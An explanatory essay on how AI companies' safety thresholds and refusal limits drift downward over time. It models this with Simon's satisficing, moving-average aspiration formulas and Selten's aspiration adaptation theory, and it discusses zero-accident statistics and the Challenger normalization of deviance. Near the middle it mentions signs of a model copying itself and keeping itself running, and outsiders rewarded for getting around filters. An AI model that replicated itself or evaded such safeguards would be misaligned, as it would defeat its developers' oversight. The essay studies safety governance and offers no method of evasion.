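# Adaptive Aspiration Levels and the Drift of Safety Thresholds in Deployed AI Systems

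## What aspiration levels and safety thresholds are

An aspiration level is the result a decision maker considers good enough to accept and stop searching. The term comes from 1930s psychology, and economists later used it to explain how people and firms choose when they cannot compare every option. Aspiration levels change with experience. For example, someone selling a house who gets no offers for two months will usually ask for less.

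Companies that build advanced AI systems also have to decide when a system is good enough to release. Many of them publish safety policies that set out how dangerous a model's abilities may become before it needs stronger protection, and what that protection must be. Each such limit is a safety threshold, a line that changes what a company or product may do once a model or a request crosses it. The companies set these thresholds themselves and revise them often. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The theory of aspiration levels offers one explanation of why such thresholds move, and in which direction.

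### Satisficing

Economic theory in the 1950s assumed that people know their alternatives, can rank every outcome and pick the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations when choices are complicated, and he proposed a simpler procedure. A person sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks at alternatives one at a time, and takes the first satisfactory one. Simon named this procedure satisficing a year later, as Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs note in *Satisficing* (2022), a survey of later research.

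Simon's example is the sale of a house. The owner settles on 15,000 dollars as an acceptable price, which is the aspiration level. Offers arrive one by one, and the owner must take or refuse each before seeing the next. The owner refuses an offer of 14,000 and takes one of 16,000, which ends the search even if a buyer would have offered 25,000 the following week. A rational owner would prefer 25,000 to 16,000, but never has both offers at once.

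Simon worked out the ideal acceptance price in an appendix. Each day, the owner should hold out for the amount they would get on average by refusing today's offers and setting the best possible acceptance price on every later day. Computing this takes nearly complete knowledge of the odds of all future offers, which owners do not have, so they start high and adjust as offers come in. Artinger and colleagues reduce the procedure to three steps: set a level; search until an option meets it; if none does within a fixed period, change the level and search again.

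Used-car dealers behave much like this. In a study that the survey describes, nearly all the dealers started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold. As a result, two almost identical cars on the same lot can have different prices only because one has been there longer.

Simon also proposed that people's aspiration levels rise when they find satisfactory options easily and fall when they find them with difficulty. He called this a "vague principle" and did not specify formulas. The fall guarantees an eventual solution, because repeated failure lowers the level until an option already available meets it. A chooser can also respond to failure by keeping the level and looking at more alternatives, and Simon described those who rely more on this response as more persistent. He also thought that upward and downward adjustments are probably not symmetrical, though he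 did not say which would be stronger.

An AI company whose new model falls short of its safety standard has the same two options. It can keep looking for better protection, which means delay, or it can accept weaker protection.

### Safety thresholds in AI companies

Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and NVIDIA. The policies share a structure. A company names a way a model could lead to severe harm, most often through biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. It describes the ability a model would need to make this possible and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the company strengthens its defenses against theft and misuse, and it holds the model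 back if those defenses are not ready.

Only six of the twelve policies contain every element that METR looked for. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. All twelve have provisions for their own revision. Thresholds are therefore expected to change, and a change is by itself only weak evidence that something has gone wrong.

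The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company has since replaced, shows most clearly the rule that connects the parts. Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were sufficiently far from the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and the matching safeguards were in place. A system like this uses three kinds of line, and the current policy on chemical and biological weapons has an example of each.

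A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy sets one for AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. This threshold appears in version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, 2026.

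A *required safeguard* is a protection a company says must be in place once a model reaches a capability threshold. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve what it calls ASL-3 protections, which include filters on the product, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security measures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy, lists these among the protections Anthropic commits to regardless of what its competitors do, unlike some other measures in the policy.

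A *refusal limit* is the point at which a product declines or blocks a request. It can come from training, which shapes what the model itself will decline, or from a separate filter that scores an exchange and blocks it when the score passes a cut-off. The ASL-3 package relies partly on filters called classifier guards, which Anthropic promises to keep at least as robust as its first generation. The policy gives no cut-off score, so Anthropic presumably sets it as an internal operating decision. Trusted users can get exemptions, so the same request may go through for one customer and fail for another.

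OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a High capability threshold for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and a Critical threshold for models that bring a threat without ready precedent. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, one of its upcoming models, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

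AI companies' own leaders set most of these levels and thresholds. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. Legislators have begun to require thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds but lets them choose the levels.

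The same people largely decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which can be hard to judge even when the threshold includes a number. One way to meet Anthropic's capability threshold for automated research is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double its baseline rate, with automation a plausible cause of much of the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold in mid-July. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, short of the required 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards "not crossed". On November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future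 models. A day earlier, it had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

### Four ways a threshold moves

The obvious way to move a threshold is to rewrite it. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic specified that its automated-research threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up progress but the overall pace stayed flat or slowed.

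A threshold's wording can also stay the same while the test for it changes. A capability threshold describes an ability in ordinary language, and someone has to turn that description into tasks, scores and safety margins. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold margin between a model's tested level and the level of concern in favor of more general requirements. Making a test stricter or more lenient changes how capable a model can be before it counts as crossing the threshold.

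A threshold also comes with a response, which is what the company must do once a model crosses it. Also in 2024, Anthropic decided that signs that a model could copy itself and keep itself running would prompt further evaluation. Previously, such signs had automatically triggered higher safety standards.

Finally, exceptions can multiply. In 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security has to withstand. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* removed a whole subject from OpenAI's framework, announcing that the company would handle the risks of AI persuasion by other means. Each exception may have a good reason, but they still add up, because a filter that exempts half the customers protects against only the other half.

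Refusal limits can change in the same four ways. A product team can change the cut-off score, swap in a new filter that scores the same text differently, replace a block with a warning, or exempt more accounts. Most of these changes don't appear in a published policy, so a reader who only compares successive versions of the policy will miss them.

### Drift, revision and erosion

A *revision* is a single deliberate, dated change to a threshold. *Drift* is the cumulative movement of a threshold through small steps, in either direction, whether or not anyone intended the total. Ten deliberate revisions can therefore add up to a drift that nobody chose. Detecting drift requires a *fixed baseline*, a dated reference that stays the same and is compared with every later version. Comparing each version only with the previous one will only ever show a small step. In its promise about its classifier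 guards, Anthropic uses the first generation as the baseline rather than last year's guards.

*Erosion* is drift or revision that lowers protection without evidence that the danger is smaller. Motive doesn't matter, so a board can erode a threshold in good faith. A large relaxation that rests on good evidence is not erosion. A company that loosens a requirement because it has spent a year failing to meet it is acting like the used-car dealer who lowers a price because time has passed, even though the danger is unchanged. Anthropic evidently sees Simon's downward adjustment as something to resist, since it writes that it will try not to revise its published safety goals "in a less ambitious direction simply because we are unable to achieve them".

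Thresholds can also tighten. Calling a change "up" or "down" is ambiguous, because a higher capability threshold lets a more dangerous model out before stronger safeguards apply, while a higher required safeguard does the reverse. It is clearer to say whether protection has grown or shrunk. It grew recently when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026 a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The simplest version of Simon's principle would predict a lower standard for release once adequate protection became harder to achieve, but the company's standard did not fall. The pause looks more like what Simon called persistence.

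All of these terms describe changes that people make to a standard, not a fixed model that gradually stops following its instructions during a long session.

### Limits of the approach

Researchers built aspiration models for people and firms choosing prices, products and bargains. The evidence in those settings is fairly good, at least for the basic procedure. Besides the car dealers, Artinger and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment with real payments in which participants examined options one at a time and stopped when one exceeded their aspiration level.

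The evidence on how aspiration levels adjust is less straightforward. *The role of aspirations and aspirations adaptation in explaining satisficing* (Schwartz, 2008) reports, based on in-depth interviews, that success in reaching profit goals is related to changes in those goals, but in a more complicated way than a simple rule would suggest. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) describes a simulation of managers who follow Simon's principle. As tasks within the organization became more interdependent, the managers' aspiration levels fluctuated and sometimes fell below zero, meaning they would accept a loss.

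Applying this to the safety thresholds of AI companies is an inference, but a reasonable one, since these companies also judge options in sequence, cannot calculate the best standard in advance, and lose something with every delay. The cases differ in two ways. A dealer learns within weeks whether a price was wrong, whereas a company guarding against a catastrophe may go years without comparable feedback. A price is also a single number set by one person, while an AI company has aspiration levels for revenue and speed of release as well as safety. Simon allowed for several goals at once, with an option acceptable only if it is satisfactory on all of them, but he gave no rule for which level to lower when no option meets them all.

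## Modelling how a threshold adjusts to experience

Simon did not give a formula for his principle. Later researchers proposed several, which differ in whether the decision maker learns from its own latest results, from the results of comparable organizations, or from discovering that it cannot meet all its goals at once. Each kind of learning can lower a safety threshold without anyone proposing a large cut, and each would leave different evidence.

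### The moving average

The simplest model moves the aspiration level by a fixed fraction of the gap between the latest result and the current level:

a(t+1) = a(t) + α(P(t) − a(t))

Here t numbers the occasions on which the decision maker gets a result, such as business quarters or product releases. The aspiration level on occasion t is a(t), the result is P(t), measured on the same scale, and the next aspiration level is a(t+1). The speed of adjustment, α (alpha), lies between 0 and 1. The level never changes if α is 0, and the next level always equals the latest result if α is 1.

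Suppose a team aims for a score of 80, gets 70, and has an α of 0.3. The gap is −10, so the level falls by 3 to 77. If the team keeps scoring 70, the next two levels are 74.9 and 73.4. Each step closes 30% of the remaining gap, so the level approaches 70.

Applied repeatedly, the formula gives an average of all past results in which recent ones count most. With α at 0.3, the latest result has a weight of 30%, the one before it 21%, and the one before that about 15%. After ten occasions, the starting level has a weight of only 3%, compared with 60% if α is 0.05. Greve (2002), in *Sticky aspirations*, attributes the speed of adjustment to managers' attention, with those who focus on current performance adjusting their levels quickly and those who focus on past performance adjusting slowly.

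### From 90 to 72 in twenty releases

In a hypothetical application of the formula to safety, a company scores each release from 0 to 100 on assurance, meaning how strongly the evidence supports the claim that its safeguards work. The company initially requires a score of 90. Each release falls 3 points below the current standard, and managers accept it because the gap looks small and delay is expensive. The speed of adjustment is 0.3.

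The first release scores 87 against a standard of 90. The standard moves by 0.3 × (87 − 90), or −0.9, to 89.1. The second release scores 86.1, again 3 points short, and the standard drops to 88.2. Every release falls 3 points short, so the standard drops by 0.9 each time and is 72 after 20 releases.

The twentieth release scores 69.9 against a standard of 72.9. Staff who compare it with the current standard report a 3-point shortfall, the same as for the first release. They would have to compare it with the original requirement of 90 to see that it falls 20.1 points short.

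The standard can fall to 72 only if release scores keep falling too, perhaps because teams stop working on safety once they are within the tolerated distance of the requirement. If every release scored 87, the standard would settle there, only 3 points below where it started. Anyone checking for this kind of drift should therefore look at whether the scores are falling along with the standard.

The fall also depends on managers accepting releases that miss the standard. A company that followed Simon's procedure strictly would keep searching until a release scored at least 90. Every accepted result would then equal or exceed the standard, so a moving average of accepted results could only hold steady or rise. The formula is not biased towards lower standards, since releases that beat the standard by 3 points would raise it by 0.9 points each time.

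Suppose a safety incident prompts the company to raise the standard by 10 points. If incidents follow a fraction p of releases, the average change per release is −0.9 + 10p, which is zero when p is 0.09. Incidents must therefore follow about 9% of releases, or one in 11, to stop the standard from falling on average. Even then, the standard loses nearly 10 points over 11 releases before the next incident restores them, so it spends most of its time below 90.

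The outcome is sensitive to α, which is hard to observe from outside a company:

| Speed of adjustment (α) | Fall per release | Standard after 20 releases | Incident rate that stops the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 84 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 72 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60 | 15% |

Few companies would tolerate serious incidents after 9% of releases. A company with good safeguards will have far fewer incidents, so it will get fewer corrections, but its low incident count provides little evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes.

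### Adding the results of other companies

Companies also look at each other. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March proposed that a firm's new goal is a weighted average of its old goal, its own results and the results of comparable organizations. Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, give the formula, here with w for the weights:

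A(t) = w₁A(t−1) + w₂P(t−1) + w₃C(t−1)

A is the goal, P is the firm's own performance, and C is the comparison group's performance. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the three add up to 1. If w₃ is zero, the formula reduces to the moving average, with w₂ as the speed of adjustment.

If the old standard in the invented example has a weight of 0.6, the company's own scores 0.3 and other companies' scores 0.1, and the other companies' scores stay at 80, the first change is 0.3 × (−3) + 0.1 × (80 − 90), or −1.9, about twice as fast as before. The other companies' scores lower the standard by less as it approaches 80, and raise it once it is below 80. The fall ends at 71, where their upward effect of 0.9 cancels the downward effect of the company's own scores. If the other companies' scores stayed at 90, the fall would end at 81. A stable comparison group therefore limits how far the standard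 falls, but the group's scores also move if the other companies are adjusting to this one.

Luo and Shinkle tested the formula on the sales goals of 388 listed US firms between 2006 and 2016. They took the goals from executive pay disclosures, which give the sales a firm must reach for its top managers to earn bonuses. Apple's goal for 2016, for example, was 215.6 billion dollars. The estimated weights were 0.844 on the previous year's sales, 0.051 on the previous year's goal, and 0.008 on the industry's median sales. The industry weight was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

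Taken at face value, the estimates imply that these firms reset their goals each year to nearly what they had just achieved. If safety standards behaved the same way, the standard in the example would fall by about 2.5 points a release and reach 39 after 20 releases. There are good reasons not to apply the estimates to safety standards. Past goals and past sales had a correlation of 0.98, which makes it difficult to separate their effects by regression. Sales goals are also meant to keep up with sales, but there is no reason for a safety standard to follow the safety of the last product.

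The weight on other firms is even less certain. It was significant when Luo and Shinkle replaced sales with return on assets or earnings per share. For sales, the result depended on the comparison group. The average of the top 25% of the industry raised a firm's goal, the average of the top 10% lowered it, and the overall industry average had no clear effect. These results follow no obvious rule, and the researchers may not know whom each firm compares itself with.

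Firms in fast-changing industries did give less weight to their old goals on all three measures of performance. AI is such an industry, so this would suggest quick adjustment. But the study closest to a safety threshold points the other way. *Aspiration formation and attention rules* (Berchicci and Tarakci, 2022) examined how US manufacturers managed toxic chemical waste, where the goal concerns a harm. In more volatile business environments, managers paid more attention to their own past goals and less to other firms. Managers at higher levels did the opposite, and at AI companies the highest levels set the thresholds. The net prediction for an AI company is unclear, because these two effects work against each other and only one study covers harm-related goals.

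Being ahead of other organizations can also pull a goal down. In field data from a US financial services company, Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002), in *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, found that goals rose with the previous goal and with performance above it, but that outperforming comparable units had a negative effect. They attributed this to managers trying to even out performance among similar units. The result looks odd until one rearranges Cyert and March's formula, with every term on the right taken from the previous period:

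change in goal = (w₂ + w₃)(P − A) − w₃(P − C)

The lead over others, P − C, enters with a minus sign, and Luo and Shinkle found the same sign in their data. On this account, a company whose safeguards are better than its rivals' would face steady pressure to lower them towards its rivals' level.

### Optimism and sudden jumps

*Aspiration Level Adaptation* (Lant, 1992) is the best-known laboratory test of these models. Groups of participants acted as the top management teams of companies in a marketing simulation and set goals over time. Lant compared three explanations of how those goals changed. Under rational expectations, a team forecasts as well as the available information allows. Under adaptive expectations, it adjusts its forecasts to correct for past errors. Under the attainment discrepancy model, it adjusts its previous goal according to how far results were above or below that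 goal. The attainment discrepancy model gave the most robust description.

Two of her findings do not fit a plain moving average. The teams tended towards optimism, setting goals higher than feedback alone would justify. One can represent this by adding a constant b to the formula:

a(t+1) = a(t) + α(P(t) − a(t)) + b

In the safety example, a b of 0.9 would stop the fall completely, and a b of 0.5 would leave the standard at 82 after 20 releases instead of 72. A modest bias can therefore offset much of the downward adjustment. But it is unclear whether optimism would raise or lower a safety standard. Managers who are optimistic about their safety team will demand more of it, while managers who are optimistic about the danger may think a lower standard is enough.

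Lant also found that the adjustments were not consistently incremental, which matters for anyone monitoring a published standard. The company in the example could leave its written requirement at 90 for ten releases while accepting lower and lower scores, and then change it to 81, the same total drop as ten steps of 0.9. A reader of the document would see only one revision, which the company could explain by the circumstances of that month.

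### Several goals, one of which gives way

The models described so far adjust a single goal. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a rule for the case Simon left open, in which a decision maker has several goals and cannot meet them all. He and Heinz Sauermann published their aspiration adaptation theory in German in 1962, and Selten's *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (1996) gave a more formal version in English.

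Economists would usually ask how many weeks of delay a point of assurance is worth. Selten's decision maker has no answer. As Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, explain, the theory treats the goals as incomparable, with no utility function that would convert them into a single score. The decision maker follows a procedure instead:

1. Choose a level for each goal from a scale of separate values. In a lecture, Selten described the possible combinations as a grid.
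2. Check whether the chosen combination is feasible. The decision maker does not know this in advance but can find out.
3. If it is feasible and there is room for improvement, raise one goal by one step, taking the most urgent goal that can still rise. Then check again.
4. If it is not feasible, lower one goal by one step and check again. The goal that gives way is the retreat variable.
5. If it is feasible and no goal can rise any further, stop and act.

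Suppose release speed is the most urgent goal and assurance is the retreat variable. The company aims to release every 12 weeks with an assurance of 90, and can just manage it. Then a new model proves harder to test, and the staff can reach only 85 in 12 weeks, so the company lowers its requirement to 85. A year later, better testing tools would let the staff reach either 90 in 12 weeks or 85 in 10 weeks. Because speed comes first, the company moves to 10 weeks and keeps the requirement at 85.

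The company absorbs each setback by lowering assurance and uses each recovery to release faster. After another such cycle, it releases every 8 weeks with assurance at 80. Its managers have traded 10 points of assurance for a release interval 4 weeks shorter, without ever considering that trade. Unlike in the moving-average example, every release met the standard in force at the time, so a record of full compliance is no evidence against this kind of drift.

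If speed is the retreat variable, the same setback lengthens the interval between releases and the requirement stays at 90. Most written safety policies prescribe this, and Anthropic's pause of November 2026 fits it. But a single case does not establish a company's order of priorities. Selten's theory allows the order to depend on the current levels, so a company might readily lower the requirement from 90 to 85 but delay a release rather than go below 80. The practical way to identify the retreat variable is to list the times when schedule and safeguards conflicted and note which one the company changed.

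### What people do when they cannot meet a goal

Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch (2012) tested the theory in a laboratory experiment, described in *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited*. Each of the 63 participants ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods, knowing only in qualitative terms how the market worked. They chose which short-term variables to control and set a target for each. Their adjustments agreed strongly with the theory's basic principles, and those who stuck with the same set of goals tended to earn more.

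Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch (2008), in *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation*, add that many participants reached a nearly stationary state, in which their targets hardly changed for several periods. These participants also tended to do better. Some of them then deliberately departed from aspiration adaptation theory to look for a more profitable state.

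A later experiment added occasional severe crises. Selten's *Experimente über dynamische Investitionsentscheidungen in einer stochastischen Umgebung* reports on 136 economics students who each managed a simulated financial institution for up to 60 periods. Half of them set explicit targets, and the other half entered balance-sheet figures directly. When a target-setter's combination of targets was feasible and could be improved, the student raised exactly one target in 80% of cases. When it was infeasible, the student lowered exactly one in 77% of cases. When it was feasible but could not be improved, the student moved on to the next period in 86% of cases. By the study's measure, random choices would have matched these predicted responses only about 13%, 13% and 6% of the time.

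This is good support for the step-by-step procedure, but the software led participants through those steps and told them whether their targets were feasible, which must have made agreement with the procedure more likely. The figures also show that one target was relaxed, but not whether it was the same target each time. They therefore leave largely untested the claim that matters most for safety, that the same goal is regularly the one relaxed.

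Before the first crisis, students without explicit targets tended to take on more and more risk. *Designing for Deliberative Goal-Based Decision Making in Environments with Rare Adverse Events* (Hohnisch, Pittnauer, Selten and colleagues, 2016) also describes this tendency from recent experiments. The exposure of students who set targets stayed roughly level. Yet 51% of them went bankrupt, against 44% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

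These experiments leave open whether people who miss a target change the target or try something else. Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues (2009) gave 128 students that choice in *Satisficing in sales competition*. Each student competed with one rival and chose a quantity to sell, a guess at the rival's quantity, and a profit target. For the first 12 periods, the software would not let a student continue until the quantity and the guess were enough to reach the target. This blocked 1,044 decisions. Students changed the target in 66% of their revisions, and changed their quantity and their guess in about 17% each. The researchers suggest that lowering a target takes no calculation, while finding a better quantity means rethinking the market, but they caution that they thought of this explanation afterwards.

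In the next 12 periods, students could go ahead even when their own figures showed the target was unreachable. The software flagged 1,368 such decisions, and the students revised only 150 of them. In the rest, they kept the target but ignored it.

An AI company that falls short of its safety requirement can therefore improve its safeguards, weaken the requirement, revise its estimate of the danger or, if nothing forces consistency, keep the requirement on paper and release anyway. The experiment suggests that a rule against releasing below the standard will create pressure to lower the standard. But the students were playing for small sums, and their choices endangered nobody. Their profit targets also rose over the first 12 periods, so they were not always inclined to settle for less.

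Failure does not reliably make people search harder either. In *Quasi-Rational R&D Behavior in an Environment with Fundamental Uncertainty*, Dimmig and Erlei (2012) had pairs of students pay for attempts to improve a product, with almost no information about where improvements lay. They expected students whose profits lagged behind their rival's to try more often, but the only behavioral effect that held up across both versions of the experiment was that past success led to more attempts. A 2018 review by Posen and colleagues, cited in *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation*, found that little more than half of studies of organizations support the idea that falling below an aspiration level triggers search. A company therefore cannot assume that its staff will show the persistence Simon described.

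### When declines become acceptable

Wall instead applies the moving average to changes in performance, so the aspiration level of the managers in her simulation is the smallest improvement they will accept.

Wall sets α to 0.5, which gives the latest change and the old level equal weight. Suppose a manager's level starts at zero and the manager suffers an unexpected drop of 0.04. The new level is −0.02, so a loss of 0.02 is now acceptable. If the manager then adopts a plan that causes a loss of 0.02, the level stays at −0.02 and the same loss is acceptable next time. One unexpected drop could in principle make a series of small declines acceptable.

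Wall simulated four managers, each making three yes-or-no choices, and ran every setting 2,500 times over 250 periods. When the managers' tasks were independent, their aspiration levels rose with the easy gains at the start and then fell back close to zero. When the tasks were moderately interdependent, the levels swung widely around zero because each manager's changes disturbed the others' results. Neither setting produced a steady slide. Organizations with interdependent tasks changed their plans in 60% of periods and ended at 86% of the best possible performance, compared with 22% and 99% for those with independent tasks.

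Wall's managers also considered more options after failing to find a satisfactory one, which probably helped them recover. Her results show that past declines can make further declines acceptable, but not that the declines add up. For declines to add up, something must keep pushing in one direction, such as the constant 3-point shortfall in the invented example. Her results follow from the assumptions she built in, including the value of α, so they show that this can happen, but not how often.

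The result on interdependence is still worth taking seriously for AI safety, because the parts of a defense affect each other. When one team retrains a model, another team's filter can become less effective. The second team may then come to regard the lower performance as normal, even though it made no decision that caused the drop.

### What the models cannot settle

The largest gap is that nobody outside an AI company knows which quantity corresponds to P. Suppose a company has had no serious incidents this year, missed its assurance requirement by 3 points, released two models late and saw a rival loosen its safeguards. If it tracks assurance, the moving average predicts a lower requirement. If it tracks delays and treats speed as urgent, Selten's theory predicts the same, provided that assurance is the retreat variable. If it tracks the rival, the prediction depends on which company was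 stricter to begin with.

If the aspiration level tracks incidents, a year without any is a success, and by Simon's principle success raises the aspiration level for outcomes. But the company may come to expect zero incidents while cutting precautions that no longer seem necessary. Anyone who applies these models has to specify whether the aspiration level is a result the company hopes for or a protection it requires, because the two can move in opposite directions.

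Knowing how far the threshold falls per release would not be enough to recover α, the speed of adjustment. The fall is α multiplied by the shortfall, so a fall of 0.9 is consistent with an α of 0.3 and a shortfall of 3, or with 0.1 and 9. A company with a small α and large shortfalls is releasing models far below its own standard, while one with a large α and small shortfalls is lowering its standard almost as soon as it misses it.

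Good reasoning can also lower a standard. If a danger changes slowly and every release provides a noisy measurement of it, the best running estimate follows the same moving-average formula, with α depending on the amount of noise. A company that learned this way that a risk was smaller than it had feared could lower its requirement along exactly the path that erosion would produce. Lant noted that adaptive learning may, over time, lead to behavior consistent with rationality. *Rationalizing Organizational Change* makes the related criticism that research on firms has rarely tested aspiration levels against rational choice, and so may have confirmed them where they played no role. An evaluator cannot tell the two explanations apart from the shape of the path and needs separate evidence about the danger.

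Although the literature on firms is large, few studies measure aspiration levels directly. Most calculate them from a formula and then use them to explain something else. Luo and Shinkle counted only eight earlier published studies that measured the goals themselves, and nearly all of those goals were financial. Safety policies provide little data for such measurements, because they appear only a few times a year, change several provisions at once and describe most requirements in words.

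A company could produce better data about itself by recording, for every release, the standard in force that day, the assurance score or closest equivalent, the decision, and what it compromised on if the release fell short. Twenty such entries would be enough to show whether scores fell after the standard did, and whether the company usually delayed the release or weakened the safeguards.

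## Reading a record without accidents

If a company loosens a safety threshold and then has no accidents, it can reasonably conclude that the looser threshold is safe against frequent harms. But the clean record is weak evidence about rare catastrophes, because the company would probably go years without one even if the threshold were unsafe.

### What fifty clean releases show

Suppose a loosened rule causes a disaster in 1 of 200 releases on average. Each release then has a 99.5% chance of avoiding one, and the chance that 50 in a row do is 0.995 to the power of 50, or 78%. A company that has made this mistake will therefore usually see no sign of it after 50 releases.

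If the old rule caused a disaster in only 1 of 2,000 releases, the chance of 50 clean ones would be 98%. The two figures are too close for the record to distinguish the rules. Someone who initially thought the higher and lower risks equally likely for the new rule should still give the higher one a 44% chance after 50 clean releases. Meanwhile, the looser rule's benefits, such as saving two weeks, show up with every release.

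Surgeons have a similar problem when they report a series of operations without a death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind them of a formula from the statistician James Hanley. If an event has not happened in n trials and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

The formula follows from the same arithmetic. If the risk per trial is p, the chance of n trials without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

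| Clean releases | Chance of this record if the risk is 1 in 200 | Upper limit on the risk (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% | 6% |
| 200 | 37% | 1.5% |
| 600 | 5% | 0.5% |

Fifty accident-free releases thus cannot rule out a risk twelve times as high as 1 in 200. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 200 would take 600 accident-free releases, or 50 years of monthly releases.

The 3/n figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits out of caution can backfire in later calculations. The paper recommends a Bayesian method, which starts with a prior, a description of how likely each level of risk is thought to be, and updates it with the data. Priors meant to assume nothing give conflicting answers. After 50 clean releases, a prior that treats all risks as equally likely gives an average risk of 1 in 52, while the Jeffreys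 prior, another common choice, gives 1 in 102. The paper instead recommends a prior based on what people already know. If earlier evidence pointed to a risk of 1 in 200 and deserved as much weight as 200 releases, 50 clean ones would lower the estimate only to 1 in 250.

This is good advice where relevant knowledge exists. For a new AI ability there may be very little, so the prior will be mostly opinion, often from people who want to release the model. The 3/n limit is crude, but nobody can lower it without more evidence.

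*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises the problem that adding several limits together exaggerates the danger. Suppose 300 releases pass without any of three kinds of accident. The limit for each kind is 1%, and the three add up to 3%. But the limit for all three together is still 1%, because the 300 releases contain no accident of any kind.

### Why AI releases are not repeated trials

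The formula assumes that the trials are independent and carry the same risk. A surgeon who repeats one procedure comes fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but AI releases don't, and most of the ways they violate them make a clean record weaker evidence of safety.

The largest difference is that models become more capable. Suppose the risk of disaster starts at 1 in 10,000 and grows by 10% with each release. The company would have an 89% chance of completing 50 releases without a disaster. If it did, it would have its longest clean record when it faced its highest risk yet, 1 in 85 on the 51st release.

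Releases also share parts. If 50 releases belong to ten families of similar models behind the same filters, one undiscovered flaw may affect a whole family at once. In the worst case, the company has only ten independent trials. The 3/n formula is too rough for so few trials, but an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 26%.

Some harms take time to appear. A person who uses a model to help make a weapon may need months to build it, so the lack of accidents since a release last month is little evidence that the model is safe.

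Counting requests instead of releases produces a huge n and a tiny upper limit, but it treats requests for recipes and computer code as if they were attempts to build a weapon. The relevant number is how often someone with the intent and the skill tried to misuse the model, and companies mostly do not know it.

If the company has strengthened its safeguards during the period the record covers, the current risk may be lower than an estimate based on the whole record.

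### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

NASA had flown 24 space shuttle missions without losing a shuttle when Challenger broke apart shortly after liftoff in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. Twenty-four launches without a loss could rule out only a loss rate above about 12%, by an exact version of the calculation above.

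Engineers had seen O-ring damage on shuttle flights before Challenger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes how they came to accept it, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. Damage on one flight might be followed by less or none on the next, so the engineers believed they had fixed the problem. When damage went beyond what they had come to accept, the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually damage was so common that it seemed normal. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* mentions one repair, a heat-resistant putty that served as an additional sealant and seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

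Each decision to fly set a precedent for the next, so NASA was in effect comparing each flight with the last one it had accepted, not with a fixed baseline.

The agency stopped flights to repair clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not delay flights and divert resources to fully analyze ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Its formal Flight Readiness Review was adversarial and open to all, but the senior people in it relied on the project groups for engineering analysis, so they ratified what those groups had already accepted. Vaughan adds that staff who had followed every rule were convinced they had done everything possible for safety. An AI company's release review has the same weakness if the reviewers see only the releasing team's account of the evidence.

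NASA strengthened its safety organization after Challenger, but budget cuts later reduced the safety staff again. According to Vaughan, the growing run of successful missions made those cuts seem legitimate. In 2003, a piece of foam from the fuel tank damaged the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing all seven crew members. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and NASA had normalized those strikes too.

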